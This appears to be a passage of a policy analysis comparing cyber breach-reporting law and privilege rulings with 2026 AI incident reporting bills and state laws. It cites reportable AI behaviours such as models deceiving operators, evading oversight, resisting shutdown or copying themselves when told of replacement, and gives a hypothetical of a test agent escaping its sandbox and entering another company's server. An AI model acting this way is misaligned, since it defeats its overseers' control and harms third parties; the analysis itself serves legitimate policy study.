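The best-known ruling followed a 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, in which an intruder stole the personal data of 100 million customers. According to *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton the day after it discovered the breach, and together they engaged the security company Mandiant to investigate at the lawyers' direction. Mandiant's report described which defenses had failed and what the bank should fix. The law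 firm received the report first and passed it to the bank's legal department, its board and some technical employees.

In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report on its data breach to customers who were suing the bank. The court found that the bank had not shown the report would have been much different without the prospect of litigation. It also noted that technical and management staff had received the report and that Mandiant had been working for the bank before the breach.

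Courts had ordered companies to hand over such reports before, and they did so in two more cases in 2021. A federal court in Washington ordered the law firm Clark Hill to produce a report it had shared with its own IT staff and the FBI. In Pennsylvania, the convenience store chain Rutter's lost a similar dispute. Its investigators had been hired to find out whether a breach had happened, and the court reasoned that the company could hardly have been preparing for a lawsuit before it knew. On that reasoning, privilege is weakest when a company is deciding whether to investigate something odd.

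CIRCIA would not have changed these outcomes, because its evidence bar would not have covered reports the companies had commissioned to understand an attack.

### What lawyers do about it

Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators, to find out how companies respond. They found that lawyers often limit investigators' direct contact with the client, restrict who at the company may see the findings, and tell investigators not to recommend improvements. Some lawyers insist on investigators who have never worked with the client, because a court may treat an existing supplier's work as ordinary business. The new investigators then have to learn the client's network during an emergency.

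Lawyers also increasingly tell investigators not to write a final report at all, especially when the findings suggest poor security. Companies with poor security may therefore get less in writing to learn from than others do. Many lawyers also refuse to give insurers, regulators or the police written material about a breach. These practices could affect many cases, since outside lawyers directed 49% of the security company CrowdStrike's investigations in 2020, according to figures that Schwarcz and colleagues cite.

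Interviews can show that a practice exists and how people explain it, but not how common it is. Some interviewees also have an interest in the answer, such as investigators who dislike taking instructions from lawyers. One complained that a client's counsel on a payment card case was a real estate attorney who did not understand the card industry's standards. Still, the account is plausible because lawyers have an obvious motive for these practices, and some had used their own professional publications to recommend skipping the written report.

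The study shows a chilling effect mostly on what companies write down, and the companies in it had generally already found a breach and were investigating it. Schwarcz and colleagues found only limited evidence that worries about confidentiality change what companies do before a breach, even though the law is fairly clear that most of that earlier work is not privileged. If fear of legal discovery strongly discouraged companies from looking for weaknesses, one would expect more evidence of a change in that earlier work. Companies may see a lawsuit as too remote to matter before a breach.

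Private lawsuits seem to drive the behavior more than reporting duties do. Lawyers worry chiefly that plaintiffs will obtain the investigators' findings. Reporting laws contribute indirectly, because potential plaintiffs learn of breaches from public notices. A confidential report to CISA does not alert them, so the study is a better argument against public disclosure than against CIRCIA. But the study also suggests that CISA may receive reports with little detail, because a company whose investigators wrote nothing down has no forensic report to preserve and less to draw on when it fills in the form.

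None of this evidence measures how often companies decide not to investigate. The interviews predate Item 1.05, and counts of Item 1.05 filings leave out suspicious events that companies ignored. CIRCIA's duties have not begun, so their effect can't be observed yet. A direct test would compare how many alerts similar companies investigated, or how long intruders went unnoticed, before and after a reporting duty took effect. The results would still be hard to interpret, because a company that investigates less also finds fewer of the intrusions researchers would need to count.

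Schwarcz and colleagues propose to protect the material that companies produce while responding to an incident, whether or not a lawyer is involved. In return, companies would have to disclose specified forensic evidence and analysis. CIRCIA does nearly the reverse, protecting the report to the government but leaving the investigation behind it open to plaintiffs. The Schwarcz proposal would let investigators write candidly and advise the client directly. But people harmed by a breach would lose access to some documents that might prove carelessness, so the proposal would be fair to them only if the required disclosures were detailed enough to replace those documents.

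## How AI incident reporting laws and bills reuse the cyber rules

AI incident laws require developers of the most advanced models to tell a government agency when something goes badly wrong, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or a loss of control over the model. California and New York have enacted such laws, and members of Congress introduced three federal bills in the summer of 2026. None of the three mentions CIRCIA or Item 1.05, but one contains most of CIRCIA's legal protections, in places almost word for word. The other two contain no bar on using incident reports as evidence or for regulation.

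### Moran's bill, the closest match to CIRCIA

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in June. The country has had no clear and formal way to learn when something goes wrong with advanced AI, his office argued in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. The Secretary of Commerce would choose which models and developers to cover. A covered developer would have to report within seven days of the date on which it "knows, or reasonably believes" that one of these things has occurred:

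- a model tries to evade human oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or get into systems without permission;
- someone steals model weights, or makes an attempt that had a credible prospect of success;
- a model has capabilities that could materially help people attack important software or infrastructure, or acquire weapons such as biological or nuclear ones;
- a model shows, unprompted, that it can materially speed up or automate AI research, and the developer believes this could have serious implications for security or public safety;
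- a near miss occurs, in which only luck or outsiders prevented one of the above.

Moran's bill has a knowledge trigger much like CIRCIA's but gives developers more than twice as long to report, although the Secretary must require faster reports of imminent or ongoing dangers. Its list of reportable events is also much broader. CIRCIA covers only harm that has happened, while the bill could require a developer to file a report because of what its model can do, even if no one has misused it yet.

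The near-miss clause applies when harm was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, and nothing the developer had put in place prevented it. A developer would have to report a case in which a user obtained dangerous instructions but lacked the skill to follow them, but not one in which its own filter blocked the instructions. This focuses reporting on cases where safeguards failed but nobody got hurt, which are often the most instructive. It also gives developers a reason to credit their safeguards when it is unclear what prevented the harm, which they can find out only by investigating.

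The protections in Moran's bill follow CIRCIA closely. Reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and submitting one does not waive privilege. The bar on using reports as evidence also covers anything "created for the sole purpose of preparing or submitting such a report", which is CIRCIA's phrase without the word "drafting". Moran's drafters may not have copied CIRCIA, since both could have used an older template. Under the shared wording, plaintiffs could probably still obtain test logs and internal memos about why a model misbehaved, as they can a hacked company's forensic report, because the developer made them to understand the model and not solely to prepare a report.

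The two bars differ from CIRCIA's in scope. Moran's evidence bar applies only in proceedings against the developer that reported, so prosecutors could use a report against someone who stole the developer's model weights. His bar on regulatory use looks stronger than CIRCIA's because it isn't limited to information obtained "solely" through a report. But it lets any agency use a report to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent a risk" to national security or public safety. That exception could undo much of the bar, since an order to withdraw a dangerous model both regulates the developer and prevents a risk.

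The bill preserves liability for the underlying incident if it can be proven with information obtained independently of the report. It omits CIRCIA's instruction that courts dismiss lawsuits based solely on the filing of a report, and CIRCIA's exception for regulators that accept the federal report in place of their own. Without that exception, a state that accepted the federal report could not use it against the developer.

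CIRCIA has no fines, but Moran's bill allows penalties of up to $2 million and counts each day of a continuing violation separately. The Secretary would have to consider the developer's culpability and any good-faith effort to comply. A developer that hid an alarming test result would therefore risk a large penalty, but the bill doesn't require any tests, and a developer that skipped the test would have nothing to report.

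### The FRONTIER Act and the state laws

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes nearly the reverse approach. It would require large developers to assess their models but give those that report incidents little protection. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill in the House in July with four colleagues. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

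The FRONTIER Act applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They would have to report a critical safety incident, which means one of four things:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident;
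- loss of control of a model;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The developer must report an incident within 72 hours of when it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that the incident has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering it. The sponsors' June draft of the Great American AI Act had allowed 15 days for ordinary reports, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

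Developers would report through a confidential channel at the Department of Commerce, which would have to limit access to staff who need the information. But the bill's freedom-of-information exemption covers outside assessors' reports, not incident reports. To keep an incident report secret, the department would have to rely on general exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information. State attorneys general could sign up to receive incident reports, and those who did could sue developers for violating the bill's transparency and reporting rules. The bill does not stop them from using the reports in other cases.

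California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report an incident. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives them 72 hours. The New York act's legislative findings describe the reports as a way for government to monitor dangerous capabilities as they emerge, a purpose close to the early warning Congress wanted from CIRCIA. Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes for New York. California officials may still pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies.

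Senator Mark Warner's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* would let companies, researchers and civil society groups report confirmed or suspected incidents to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but would not require them to. The institute would keep the submissions confidential. It would publish selected cases in an anonymized database, after consulting the developer about any safety incident.

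| | CIRCIA | Moran's bill | FRONTIER Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reasonable belief | Knowledge or reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief | Discovery | Knowledge of the incident | None |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 7 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | None |
| Public access to reports | Exempt | Exempt | Confidential, but no express exemption | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt, with a public anonymized database |
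| Evidence bar | Yes | Yes, in cases against the developer | No | No | No | No |
| Regulatory-use bar | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with a broad safety exception | No | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty for not reporting | No fine; subpoena, then contempt | $2m a day | $1m per violation per day | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations | None |

Warner's bill includes a fine of at least $100,000 a day, but the fine is for releasing a model without first giving the National Security Agency access to it. The bill's only protection from lawsuits covers a separate pilot program for sharing intelligence about foreign threats.

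### Which of these are law

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The federal bills have not left committee. Moran's went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in June, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026), and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as referred to the same committee and one other. Warner's went to the Senate Commerce Committee in July, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th)* (2026). None of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. That week Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from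 erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive and President Trump as opposed to regulation. All three bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless it passes them first.

The FRONTIER Act would also displace the state laws by barring states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois measure, SB 315, as its targets. New York has a way to avoid duplicate reports without federal preemption. A state office can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*.

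### How an AI developer differs from a hacked company

An AI incident most resembles a cyber incident when someone steals a model's weights. The developer is the victim of a crime, it may not know at first how far the intruder got, and an early warning could help other developers defend themselves. The developer might also have to report the theft under the cyber rules. Information technology is a critical infrastructure sector, so CISA's proposed rule would probably cover a large AI developer, and the theft of its most valuable files would be a serious loss of confidentiality. A publicly traded developer would also have to consider whether Item 1.05 requires it to disclose the theft.

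The comparison is weaker when the model itself misbehaves. A developer that reports its model deceived its staff is reporting a fault in its own product, and there may be no intruder to blame. It is more like a carmaker that has found faulty brakes in its cars. The report is closer to an admission, so the developer has more reason to want legal protection, and injured people have more reason to object to that protection.

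AI developers may also have less incentive to investigate than hacked companies do. A hacked company gains from getting the intruder out, but an AI developer that finds a dangerous capability may have to delay a profitable release, and much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people. Outsiders also learn about many cyberattacks anyway, but they may never learn that an unreleased model tried to avoid shutdown.

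Most important, a developer often learns of such behavior through its own tests, so it can avoid some reporting duties by not testing. The temptation to skip tests probably varies by subject. Developers will measure how well a model writes code and finds software flaws because customers pay for those skills, and in doing so they will learn something about its ability to attack systems. Far fewer customers pay for a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen, so developers have less commercial reason to run one.

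Legislators have remedies that would be hard to apply to the hundreds of thousands of organizations under CIRCIA, such as having officials and auditors examine companies closely. That is feasible under the FRONTIER Act because it focuses on a "handful of companies", according to Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

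The FRONTIER Act relies heavily on that. A developer counts as large if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Each large developer must publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it has. It must also send the government a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would need a licensed outside organization to assess their safety measures at least every six months. Skipping a planned test would be a violation in itself, with a fine of up to $1 million a day.

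A developer below the threshold for a large developer would have to report critical safety incidents but would not need a plan or an auditor. Plans can be vague, although the Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for them.

Employees can also act as a check because they may know which tests managers canceled. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, SB 53 and the Illinois measure protect whistleblowers and require developers to inform covered employees of their rights and give them a way to raise concerns anonymously. The June draft of the Great American AI Act also banned retaliation against employees who report violations, but the FRONTIER Act has no such provision.

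### When a test result counts as an incident

Safety testers often try to make a model misbehave. They might give it a goal, tell it that it will be replaced, and watch whether it tries to copy itself. If developers had to report every time a model misbehaved in a test, those who tested most thoroughly would file the most reports, and the agency would receive many reports of behavior that testers had provoked. Several of the AI laws and bills therefore exclude some test results, much as CISA's proposal excludes outages that hired hackers cause by accident.

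The FRONTIER Act excludes deception that occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior", and California's SB 53 has nearly the same exclusion. Both exclusions apply only to deception. A loss of control during a test would still count under the FRONTIER Act, while SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

Moran's bill has a narrower exclusion for misbehavior, which applies only if the behavior arose solely through an evaluation designed to elicit it, the model is not in production deployment, and the behavior is not "indicative of analogous ...". Few test results would meet the last condition, because the usual purpose of such a test is to learn how the model might behave once people are using it. The exclusion does not cover dangerous capabilities, so a developer that discovers one in a test would have to report it.

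Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased AI agent's hacking skills against practice targets in a closed environment. On Monday morning, engineers notice unexplained network traffic. By 15:00 on Tuesday, they have established that the agent got out through a misconfigured connection, found a working password and entered another company's server, where it read some files. They shut the agent down. Nobody is hurt, and the model's weights never left the developer's systems.

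Under Moran's bill, the developer would almost certainly have to report the incident, because the agent gained unauthorized access to an outside system, which is on the list. The developer could argue that the test was designed to elicit hacking, but it was not designed to elicit an escape. The developer would also struggle to show that a released version would never do the same. The report would be due by the following Tuesday, or sooner if the danger was continuing. The developer might also have to report the agent's skill as a dangerous cyber capability.

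Under the FRONTIER Act, whether the developer must report the incident depends on the meaning of "loss of control", which the bill does not define. The harm is far below the catastrophic threshold and nobody gained access to the weights, so if the agent didn't deceive its developer, loss of control is the only remaining ground for a report. The developer arguably lost control because the agent was moving through someone else's server, in which case the report is due at 15:00 on Friday. But it arguably kept control because it could shut the agent down once it noticed. California would not require a report, since nobody died or was injured.

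If an AI model escapes into another company's system, its developer cannot count on secrecy, even if it decides that it owes no report. The other company may find the intrusion in its own logs and may have to report it to CISA if the damage is serious enough. CIRCIA's regulatory-use bar protects only the company that files the report, so it would not shield the AI developer. Such an escape resembles an ordinary cyberattack more than most AI incidents do, because someone else has evidence of it.

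### Whether to compel reports and whether to protect them

Warner's bill would make reporting voluntary, as cyber policy mostly did before 2022. A voluntary system avoids penalizing a developer for what it finds, and outside researchers can contribute. But few of the Hive group's victims reported their attacks, which gives little reason to expect developers to volunteer their most embarrassing failures. The bill also doesn't bar reports from being used as evidence, so a cautious company lawyer would have reason to advise against submitting them.

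Moran and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want mandatory reports. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 also let members of the public report incidents through official channels. Public reports could help when a developer doesn't know about a failure or disputes it, but they would be less useful for behavior that only the developer's staff can see.

AI incident reporting laws and bills differ on whether to protect a developer's report from being used against it. The argument for Moran's approach is that a developer will investigate and write more candidly with this protection. The objection is that it weakens accountability by denying regulators and injured people what may be the clearest account of what went wrong. The SEC made a similar argument for holding companies liable for their Item 1.05 filings. The objection is stronger for AI than for hacking because the developer built the product and may be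 the only one with the evidence.

Moran's evidence bar is narrow enough to address part of this concern, because plaintiffs could still demand the test logs and question the engineers, provided they knew there was something to sue over. His regulatory-use bar is harder to justify. If a developer reports that its model helped a user plan an attack, a state regulator that learned of this only from the report could not penalize the developer for poor safeguards.

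The FRONTIER Act's one broad liability shield protects the outside assessors. A licensed assessor would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it had assessed, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. The sponsors may have feared that nobody would accept the job otherwise. Under this immunity, victims could not sue an assessor that carelessly missed a dangerous capability, though it could lose its license.
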